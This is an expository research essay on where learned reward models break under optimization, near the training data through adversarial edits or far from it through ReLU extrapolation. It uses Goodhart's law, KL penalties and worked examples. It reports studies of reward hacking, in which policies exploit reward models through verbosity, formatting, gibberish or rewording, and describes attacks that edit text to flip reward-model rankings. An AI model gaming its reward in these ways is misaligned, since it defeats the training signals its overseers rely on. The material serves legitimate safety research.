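# Where a Learned Reward Breaks Under Optimization: Close to Its Training Data or Far From It

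## Two ways a learned reward can fail under optimization

A learned reward is a function that developers fit to examples or human judgments to score every possible input. The score stands in for the true reward, which is hard to measure directly, such as how helpful a reply is or how tightly a new molecule would bind to its target. Developers then usually run an optimizer, which is any process that searches for inputs with high scores. But the function is accurate only where it had examples, so the search also finds inputs whose scores are too high. One account of this failure places the overrated inputs a small change away from ordinary ones, while the other places them far away, in regions unlike any training data, where nothing corrects the score as it keeps rising.

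Much of the evidence comes from language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies that score well. The reward model is itself a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next word. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can use that program as the reward. No program checks for tone or helpfulness, so developers still rely on a learned reward for those.

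### From comparisons to a score

Liu and colleagues give an example of such a comparison. Asked who the South African president is, one model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source, and the human rater preferred that reply. The Bradley–Terry model turns choices like this into numbers. It assumes that each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

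$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 2 gives the better reply an 88% chance. To fit a reward model $\hat r_\phi$, developers adjust its parameters $\phi$ until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\phi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \hat r_\phi(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

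over $n$ comparisons, where $y_{w,i}$ is the reply that the rater chose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, and a score of 17 means nothing by itself. The loss also includes only the pairs that raters saw. The data barely constrain the score of a reply unlike any in those pairs, so that score depends on whatever trend the network learned from them.

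### Why an optimizer selects for errors

Let $x$ now stand for a whole input, prompt and reply together. The learned reward is then the true reward plus an error:

$$\hat r(x) = r(x) + e(x)$$

Where $e(x)$ is well above zero, the learned reward overrates the input. The equation assumes that a numerical true reward exists. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions this because, if raters only compare replies, their judgments may determine only an ordering. This is a good reason not to read much into the size of $e$. The objection is weaker against the idea of an overrated input, since we can still ask whether the learned reward ranks a reply above others that people would prefer.

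An optimizer has access only to the sum of the true reward and the error. Even the simplest one, best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest score, selects for errors that raise the score. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration by James Smith and Robert Winkler, the decision theorists who named the effect in 2006. Three options are all truly worth zero, and each is estimated with independent, unbiased noise of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This bias comes entirely from choosing the highest estimate. With a thousand options, the highest estimate would average about 3.2.

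Real errors are uneven and tend to be largest where data are thin. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where such errors wipe out the entire predicted gain. An analyst fits a straight line to past outcomes of randomly assigned treatments, and the model passes checks of accuracy, stability and calibration. Because the line slopes upward, the analyst recommends the largest treatment available, where the real outcome is zero. The checks missed the error because they tested the line across the mix of treatments in the past data, while the recommendation relied only on its prediction at one end of the range.

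Liu and colleagues likewise argue that a reward model's accuracy on the distribution of replies that raters saw doesn't guarantee accuracy on the distribution that training later produces. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain that the quality of replies usually improves along with the score at first, but further optimization makes the replies worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

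### A short steep step or a long shallow one

Suppose the optimizer starts from an ordinary input and moves a distance $d$ to a new one. The error grows by $d$ times its average slope along the path. A slope of 50 over a distance of 0.1 adds 5 to the error, and so does a slope of 0.05 over a distance of 100.

The short steep step leads to a near optimum. The best-known similar case is the adversarial example, an input that someone deliberately alters slightly to make a model misjudge it, such as a photograph with a few imperceptibly changed pixels. Since the input has hardly changed, the true reward usually hasn't either, so almost all of the gain is error. The long shallow step leads to a far optimum. For example, if longer replies were mostly better in the training comparisons, a reward model may extend that trend in a straight line to hundred-page replies, which no rater saw and no user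 would want. The learned reward never changes abruptly along the way, but it rises slightly too much with each increase in length, and the error adds up.

Both dangers appear in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Its main example is a reinforcement learning agent in a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent never finished the race. Instead it circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets over and over as they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players. That reward was the game's own score, but the post also considers learning a reward from many similar games and describes two ways this could fail. First, the extrapolation could be wrong. An agent that knows only games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor where the stakes are higher.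 Second, and "more subtly", adversarial examples in the network could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

Six months earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) warned that neural networks standing in for abstract concepts are vulnerable to "adversarial counterexamples". It also warned about learned rewards that have pathologically high values along even one dimension of a large space. The paper noted that training a model to resist counterexamples would address only part of the problem. Neither text estimates which danger is greater.

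The usual contrast between near and far combines two separate questions: where the overrated input lies, and whether the score climbs steadily on the way there or stays flat and then jumps at some rare pattern. The average slope doesn't distinguish a steady climb from a sudden jump, since a gain of 5 can come from a hundred equal steps or from one large step after ninety-nine that add nothing. Even a crude search can follow a steady climb, because every small move in the right direction raises the score, whereas finding a rare pattern takes luck or a lot of searching.

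Rare flaws and steady trends can both occur either near the training data or far from it. Near the data, a tiny perturbation can raise the score smoothly from the first step. A rare flaw can also lie far from the data. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that gibberish found by a search outscored careful answers, while random strings of tokens scored badly, so being unlike the training data is not enough to earn a high score.

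### What counts as far

Distance from the training data can be measured in several ways, and the results can conflict for the same input. The simplest measure is distance in input space, such as the number of changed pixels or words. Another is based on probability. An input is out of distribution if it is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) found that adversarial images lie mainly in regions where the training distribution has low probability, even though people can hardly tell them from the originals. Such an image is close to the training data in input space but far from it in terms of probability.

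Probability can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported that models trained to estimate the probability density of photographs of dogs, trucks, horses and other common things gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed that this happens because the densest region of a distribution need not be where its samples fall. A standard normal distribution in a thousand dimensions is densest at its centre, yet practically every sample lies about 32 units away from it. An input at the centre would have a higher probability density than any real sample, even though it would resemble none of them.

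A third kind of distance uses the network's internal features, the numbers (several thousand in a typical language model) from which the last layer computes the score. Miao and colleagues trained a reward model whose features keep only information relevant to human preference. In that feature space, they compared replies that exploit the reward model with ordinary replies from the language model before reinforcement learning. The exploiting replies were clearly far from the ordinary ones by Mahalanobis distance, which treats even a small deviation as large if the ordinary replies vary little in that direction.

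KL divergence, the measure that experiments on language models report most often, compares policies instead of inputs. A policy is a model seen as a rule for producing outputs, and the divergence of a trained policy $\pi$ from its starting policy $\pi_0$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training, to keep the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is reliable. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can stay close by this measure and still produce wildly overrated outputs. Suppose a policy behaves normally except that one in ten thousand of its replies scores a million. Its average score rises by about 100. If the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values thin out more slowly than any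 exponential, the policy can make its extreme outputs ever higher-scoring and ever rarer, so that the divergence shrinks towards zero while the average gain holds. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and for those a small divergence does limit the gain. The theorem therefore shows that a KL penalty can't guarantee protection when scores are heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues did not observe the failure itself.

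A large divergence can also be harmless. If a model opens one reply in a million with a certain polite phrase, training it to do so every time produces a KL divergence of about 14 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) and may not change the quality of its replies. KL divergence therefore measures how much the policy has changed, but not whether its overrated outputs are near or far in any of the other senses.

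### Goodhart's law and its four types

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens when someone uses a proxy for a goal.

In the regressional type, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise, as with the three worthless options above. This affects every inexact measure, but it is mild. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, a higher proxy still means a higher goal on average, though the goal rises by less than the proxy does. In the extremal type, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The fitted relationship may have been too simple, like a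 low-degree polynomial whose missing terms hardly mattered in the observed range. Or the system may behave differently in the new region, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure. Causal failures come from acting on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, such as a teacher raising grades without improving learning. Adversarial failures require a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

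Extremal failure resembles failure far from the training data, especially when the fitted model was too simple. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and warn that weak optimization may give no sign of a failure that appears under stronger optimization. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) classify the boat race as extremal because circling in a lagoon takes the score outside the domain where it made sense.

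No failure type matches the near picture exactly. It resembles regressional failure because the error lies among the training data. But a search that can follow the slope of the error finds much larger errors than a lucky draw from random noise would, and we can no longer assume that the goal still rises on average.

Adversarial examples are not a type of adversarial Goodhart either, despite the name. An adversarial example is a kind of input, whereas adversarial Goodhart is a situation with two agents, where the second may exploit any gap between proxy and goal, near the training data or far from it. In *The Goodhart Game*, John Maxwell (2019) objects to the analogy between adversarial examples and Goodhart's law for a related reason. In an ordinary case of Goodhart's law, nobody is trying to make the model fail, and the system picks whatever input maximizes its score. Commenters on his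 post also disagreed about what counts as an adversarial example. One held that close-ups of the sun that a detector mistakes for cats don't count, because they are far from any likely starting image. Maxwell counted any input that someone can deliberately use to fool a model.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) points out that someone attacking an image classifier can edit pixels at will, whereas an agent has to produce misleading observations through its environment. A robot may have no way to create the exact pattern of light that its learned reward overrates. This is easier for a language model, because the reward model reads the text that the policy writes. The policy must still produce overrated text at least occasionally before training can reinforce it.

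## How small changes near the data raise the score

An optimum close to the training data requires a direction in which the learned reward rises steeply while the true reward barely changes. Two explanations of why such directions exist come from research on image classifiers, and both apply to learned rewards.

### Many tiny changes that add up

Early explanations blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the reverse: networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Consider a learned reward that is just a weighted sum of $n$ input coordinates, $\hat r(x) = w \cdot x$, and a search that may change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$. The best it can do is move every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of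 its weight's sign. The score then rises by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, each weight is 0.01 in size, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If each coordinate moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, it adds only 0.0001, but together they add 1.0. If each coordinate instead moves by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2} = 0.01$. The aligned change therefore has a hundred times the effect of a typical random one, even though each coordinate moves the same distance in both cases.

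Whether 1.0 is a lot depends on how much scores normally vary. If the coordinates of ordinary inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of one, the score also has a standard deviation of one. Changing every coordinate by 1% of its standard deviation then moves the score by one standard deviation.

With weights of equal size, the aligned change moves the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as a random one, which is 10 times for a hundred coordinates and 1,000 times for a million. In high dimensions, a directed search can therefore raise the score substantially, while random noise barely affects it. Random trials would almost never find the aligned change, but a single gradient calculation gives the sign of every weight.

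In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a neural network's input by taking one step along the signs of the gradient at that input, using the gradient in place of a linear model's weights. Their simplest result was for a model that was itself linear, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A step of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%, though people could still read the digits.

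Many real networks are only piecewise linear, meaning they are exactly linear within each of finitely many regions of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction does. The small gains can still add up if the slope points in roughly the same direction from one region to the next, but the formula above is then only an approximation.

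The aligned change must also raise the learned reward by more than it raises the true reward. If the true reward were the same weighted sum, the gain of 1.0 would be genuine. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a version of this condition for when the classifier and the truth are both linear, in which an adversarial example exists if the input lies further from the true boundary than from the learned one. For a learned reward, we then need to explain why training would put weight on things that people don't care about.

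### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that such patterns really do help the model predict. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is above zero. It is robust if the correlation survives when an adversary makes the worst allowed small change $\delta$ to each input:

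$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A fragile feature is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over fragile ones.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image they picked a wrong class, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match, so an obvious picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, against 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. This suggests that the alterations contained information useful for classifying normal pictures and were not just quirks of the original network.

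A harder version assigned all the images of a class to the same wrong class. The features a person could see now consistently matched the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would have done badly on the test. The new network still reached 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

Fragile features and the linear account are compatible, as a made-up example with the same weights shows. Let each of 10,000 coordinates equal 0.03 times the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of one. The sign of a single coordinate matches the label only 51% of the time. The sum, with weights of 0.01, averages +3 or −3 with a standard deviation of one, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But lowering every coordinate by 0.06, which is much less than the noise, turns a typical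 positive case into a typical negative one. More data would not get rid of these weights, because they are the best ones for predicting the label.

Not every adversarial example works this way, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. Crawford and colleagues distinguished the two kinds by testing each altered image on four more networks, trained identically from different random starting points. If the image barely changed those networks' outputs, they called it an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploited a quirk of the original network. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, about 64% of the successful attacks shifted the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. The smallest attacks therefore rely heavily on quirks of one network, while slightly larger ones exploit patterns that all the networks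 have learned.

Image classifiers remain vulnerable in 2026 to small pixel changes chosen to fool them, unless developers train them to resist such changes. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its full range, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 94.1% to 0.7%. In the same experiments, the accuracy of one trained on adversarial examples fell from 87.8% to 61.6%.

The linear account mainly explains why small changes can raise a learned reward so much. Any model that adds up many small contributions has a steep direction, and an optimizer with access to gradients can find it quickly. The features account explains where the weakness comes from. If raters' choices happen to correlate with some pattern, a reward model will use it, and a second reward model fitted to the same comparisons probably will too. High accuracy on new comparisons doesn't rule this out, because the pattern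 helps predict those choices as well.

The pattern may have some meaning. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as the whiskers of a cat. The counterpart in text might be a "therefore" at the start of a step, which is common in good arguments and easy to add to a bad one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity, deference and formatting among the surface traits that optimizers amplify. Formatting can change within a few tokens, but a reply can't become much longer while staying close to the original, so verbosity is mostly a problem far from the training data.

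### What counts as a small change to text

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector of several thousand numbers, so a reply of 200 tokens may have hundreds of thousands of coordinates. On the linear account, that should make the reply extremely vulnerable to small changes. But a policy can only change a reply by replacing one token with another. Each replacement changes thousands of coordinates at once, seldom in exactly the direction of the gradient, so the policy can't move each coordinate by 1%.

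*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much protection comes from limiting an attack to real tokens. It tests process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning, on flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. Adding a single freely adjustable vector raised one small model's scores substantially. Adding a single real token raised its average only from 0.237 to 0.289, and it took a string of 100 optimized tokens to reach 0.954.

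One measure of a small change is the number of edits. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, took replies that a reward model correctly scored below a better reply and edited them to try to reverse the ranking. One method inserted, deleted or swapped characters and words, a second used gradients to replace tokens, and a third substituted words that were plausible in context according to a language model. Within 512 steps, these methods succeeded in 93%, 95% and 99% of cases respectively. They took about 98, 94 and 49 steps on average, counting each failure as 512.

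Those success rates show that a directed search finds flaws in the reward model almost everywhere it is run. But fifty or a hundred edits can leave little of a short reply intact, so many of the results may not seem close to the original to a reader. Undirected changes, by contrast, rarely raise the score, as in the linear example. When Tamber and colleagues inserted a random unrelated sentence into a good reply, the score rose in only 2.3% of cases.

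The other common measure counts an edit as small if the reply keeps its meaning. This is more relevant to a near optimum, since replies with the same meaning should usually have about the same true reward, but it is harder to check. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a procedure that finds the words a reward model is most sensitive to, has GPT-4o reword the text at just those places, and repeats this until the model's preference flips. The procedure worked on examples from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models that led the standard benchmark.

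In one example, a user says that drinking makes them feel better. The better reply suggests breathing exercises, while the worse one expresses happiness that the user enjoys alcohol. Rewording both replies without changing their advice reverses the model's ranking of them. However, the better reply now begins with a breezy "Wow", and a human rater might reasonably mark it down a little for that. Small shifts in tone like this make it hard to tell how much of a score change is error.

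Such rewordings may also be farther from the originals than they look. The same work trained a classifier to tell reworded pairs from the original ones using the reward model's internal features. The classifier scored 51% on one Skywork model's raw features, no better than guessing. It scored 95% on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses those features as a longer list with few active entries. The rewordings stayed close in meaning but activated recognizably different features.

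### How far rewording moves a score

Unoptimized rewording has a modest effect on most reward models. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to pairs of replies and checked whether reward models still preferred the better one. For a reward model they trained in the standard way, automatic paraphrasing cut accuracy by about 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of question. Other edits, including typos and misleading comments in code, cut it by 9 to 22 points. Some edits lowered leading models' accuracy to below chance.

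The answer format in the benchmark's mathematics questions looks very much like a fragile feature, because it predicted correctness perfectly and a trivial edit reversed that relationship. Every correct solution put its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

The process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested were steadier. Rephrasing, padding or shortening correct reasoning changed the average score by between −0.01 and −0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most individual changes were below 0.1. Rephrasing had a much larger effect on scores from a smaller model in the same family as one of these, after a policy had trained against it. Training raised the policy's average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing its solutions lowered this to 0.472, so 43% of the gain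 depended on wording. Tiwari and colleagues did not test the smaller model on ordinary rewordings, so it may have been more sensitive to style from the start.

The training experiment also shows that small changes near the data can't explain all of the gain in score. The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but the policy's accuracy during training never rose above about 4%, so most of the surviving gain can't have come from correct answers. It must have come from something else that rephrasing doesn't change.

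The instability is greater in general-purpose models that developers use as judges without training them for the job. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed such models videos of robots and asked for a progress score from 1 to 5. They kept the video the same and reworded only the goal, for example by describing the desired result instead of the action. Across the different kinds of rewording, the same video received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a successful one (4 or 5) in 5–16% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15–30% with GPT-5.1 and 48–61% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The rate was 3–11% for two smaller models trained to score robot videos. Larger models within a family were, if anything, less stable.

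A robot can't exploit this weakness, because a person writes the goal. But the scores still determine which behaviour is chosen, so the experiment helps show the harm such errors cause.

### How much harm a near optimum can do

Suppose the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If an optimizer starts from an ordinary input $x$ and ends at a near optimum $x'$ a distance $d$ away, then

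$$r(x') \ge r(x) - Ld$$

When $Ld$ is small, the result is about as good as the starting point. The optimization is wasted and the higher score is misleading, but little harm is done. In this respect, a near optimum is much less worrying than a far one, for which $d$ is large and the inequality guarantees almost nothing.

The loss can be larger when the optimizer chooses among several options. For example, one reply might have a true reward of 8 and another 3. If a quirk of wording adds 6 to the worse reply's score, the optimizer picks that reply and loses 5 in true reward, even though the quirk itself doesn't lower the reply's true reward. The loss depends on how much the ordinary options differ in true reward.

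If the quirk is equally likely to turn up in good and bad options, the worst it can do on average is make the choice random. Jeung and colleagues' selection test fits this well. Each judge picked the best of 20 robot videos, and the researchers measured how far its pick fell short of the actual best on a five-point scale. Random picks fell short by 1.40 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the least stable of the three judges in this comparison, fell short by 1.33, barely better than random, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short by 0.58. These two models had the same average error when scoring single videos. In a separate comparison of eleven models, instability correlated strongly with poor choices (0.88), although some of this may reflect that worse judges are also less stable.

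If a language model chooses at random among its ordinary replies, its quality falls back to what it was before optimization. That is disappointing but usually tolerable, unless even a few of the options are disastrous. An agent might be choosing between restoring a backup and deleting it, or a system might use a score threshold to decide whether to carry out a plan. A small error in the score can then lead to an action with very different results from the alternative.

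A small edit can also change the true reward. Deleting the word "not" from medical advice, or moving a decimal point in a dose, makes $L$ very large. The danger in these cases is that the learned reward is too flat, so it barely falls when the true reward drops. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted a false assumption into a reasoning step, one process reward model lowered its score by only 0.15 on average, and another by 0.78. A flat score doesn't favor the mistake, but it penalizes it so little that optimization may still produce it if something else about the reply raises the score.

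Finally, errors may fall unevenly on good and bad options. A person who wants a harmful plan approved can search for wording that raises its score, and will use that wording only for the harmful plan. The editing attacks by Tamber and colleagues worked this way, always starting from the worse reply. Training a policy does not favor bad replies like this, so the policy would do worse than random only if the overrated wording were easier to produce with bad content than with good.

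## How the score grows without limit far from the data

An optimum far from the training data requires a direction in which the learned reward is still rising where the training examples run out. This is simpler than what an optimum near the data requires, which is many small contributions that line up. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a standard building block, can extend the rise in a straight line however far the optimizer goes.

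### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, it applies $\mathrm{relu}(t) = \max(0, t)$. A network stacks $L$ layers of these units. Starting from $h_0 = x$, layer $k$ computes $h_k$, and the last step turns the final layer into a score:

$$h_k = \mathrm{relu}(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k), \qquad \hat r(x) = w \cdot h_L + c$$

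Take one input and note which units are on, meaning that their sums are positive. As long as this pattern stays the same, every unit that is on passes its sum through unchanged, and every unit that is off contributes zero. Layer $k$ then acts like multiplication by a fixed matrix $D_k$, which has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. With two layers, the score becomes

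$$\hat r(x) = w^\top D_2\big(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + c = v \cdot x + a$$

Multiplying out the matrices leaves a single slope vector $v$ and a single constant $a$. More layers only make the product longer.

The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. A first-layer unit is on for every input on one side of a flat boundary. For a given first-layer pattern, each second-layer sum is also a linear function of the input, so it adds another flat boundary, and the same holds in later layers once the pattern of the earlier layers is fixed. The region is therefore convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. The score has no jumps, and its slope can change only at a boundary between regions. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling all preserve this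 structure.

### Every ray ends in a single region

Suppose an optimizer moves outward from the origin in a fixed direction $x$, through the inputs $\alpha x$ for larger and larger $\alpha$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the optimizer eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each region is convex, so if two points on the ray lie in the same region, every point between them does too. The ray therefore can't leave a region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them. The same argument works for a straight path from any other starting point.

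In that last region, the score along the ray is

$$\hat r(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v \cdot x) + a$$

Hein and colleagues studied image classifiers, which have one output per class and convert the outputs into confidences that add up to 100%. Far enough along a ray, every output is a straight line in $\alpha$. The gap between the output with the largest slope and the others keeps growing, so the confidence for that class approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical slope vectors in the last region.

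The distances can be modest. In one experiment, researchers multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until each classifier was 99.9% confident of some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on different sets of small photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

The result does not carry over directly to a learned reward, because confidence depends only on the gaps between outputs and can approach 100% even while every output falls. A learned reward has a single output, and the sign of its final slope, $v \cdot x$, determines how the score behaves far from the data. The score rises without limit if the slope is positive, stays constant if it is zero, and falls without limit if it is negative. The learned reward is therefore unbounded above exactly when at least one direction has a positive final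 slope.

Some ReLU networks have no direction in which the score grows without limit. One example is $-|x| = -\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, a two-unit network that slopes down on both sides and never exceeds zero. But a network with thousands of input coordinates has to level off or turn down in every direction, because the score has no maximum if it keeps rising in even one.

### A reward whose data stop at the peak

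Suppose the true reward depends on a single quantity $x$, such as the amount of detail in a reply, and equals $2x - x^2$. It rises to a peak of 1 at $x = 1$ and then falls faster and faster. All the training examples lie between 0 and 1, so in the data more detail is always better. A network with two units fits them well:

$$\hat r(x) = 1.5\,\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x - 0.5)$$

The network's slope is 1.5 from 0 to 0.5, where the second unit turns on and reduces the slope to 0.5. The network matches the true reward exactly at 0, 0.5 and 1. Between those points, its straight pieces run below the curve by at most 0.0625. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the general bound on this gap. Over an interval of width $h$, a straight piece that joins two points on a curve differs from it by at most $h^2/8$ times the largest size of the curve's second derivative.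 Here $h$ is 0.5 and the second derivative has size 2, so the bound is 0.0625.

Nothing turns the network's slope down after $x = 1$. From 0.5 onward its score is $0.5x + 0.5$, and the error is $(x-1)(x-0.5)$.

| $x$ | Learned reward | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | −0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | −80 | 85.5 |

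Just outside the data, the error is no larger than inside it. By $x = 10$, it is more than a thousand times the largest error inside the data. Most of this growth comes from the true reward, which falls by 81 between $x = 1$ and $x = 10$, while the learned reward rises by only 4.5.

The error is even larger on the negative side, where the true reward at $x = -10$ is −120 and the network's score is 0. But maximizing the score does not lead there, because every positive $x$ has a higher score. A large error far from the data is dangerous only if the score there is also high.

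More examples between 0 and 1 would not solve the problem. Suppose the examples are 0.01 apart and the network joins them with straight lines. Its largest error inside the data drops to 0.000025, but the last line still slopes upward, at 0.01, so the score grows without limit, only fifty times more slowly. An optimizer that continued until the score reached 5.5 would stop at $x = 451$, where the true reward is about −202,500.

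A single example on the far side of the peak would help much more. The true reward at $x = 1.5$ is 0.75. If the network joins this point to the one at $x = 1$ and continues in a straight line, its slope beyond $x = 1$ is −0.5. Its score is then highest at $x = 1$, where the true reward also peaks. The network's scores at large $x$ would still be wrong, but they would be low enough that an optimizer would not choose those points.

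### What training does beyond the data

The data between 0 and 1 don't force the score to keep rising past $x = 1$. Adding a third unit, $-0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, leaves every score in that range unchanged and holds the score at exactly 1 for all larger $x$. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation*, proved that with a single input coordinate, for any finite set of points, some ReLU network passes through all of them and stays constant beyond both ends. Whether the score grows without limit therefore depends on which of the possible fits training produces.

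*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proved that some training sets lead very wide networks without layer normalization to make predictions that grow without limit far from the data. Layer normalization rescales a network's internal vectors, which can keep the score bounded.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out how soon the straight line begins. The argument about regions leaves this open, because it says only that a last region exists, and a wide network may have so many regions that the last one starts extremely far away. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks in an idealized limit, with infinitely many hidden units and gradient descent in infinitely small steps on the squared error. Take any direction $v$ and a point at distance $t$ along it. As $t$ grows, the slope of the network over the next stretch of length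 $h$ approaches a constant $\beta_v$ that depends on the direction and the training data:

$$\frac{\hat r\big((t+h)v\big) - \hat r(tv)}{h} \;\to\; \beta_v$$

The remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$, up to a constant factor. This rate comes from how hidden units switch on or off as $t$ grows. At the point $tv$, a unit with weights $u$ and constant $b$ has the sum $t(u \cdot v) + b$, which has the same sign as $u \cdot v + b/t$. When $t is large, $b/t$ hardly matters, and the sign of $u \cdot v$ determines whether the unit is on. The only units that have yet to switch are those for which $u \cdot v$ is closer to zero than $b/t$. Their share of all units falls in proportion to $1/t$, so the slope can hardly change at large distances.

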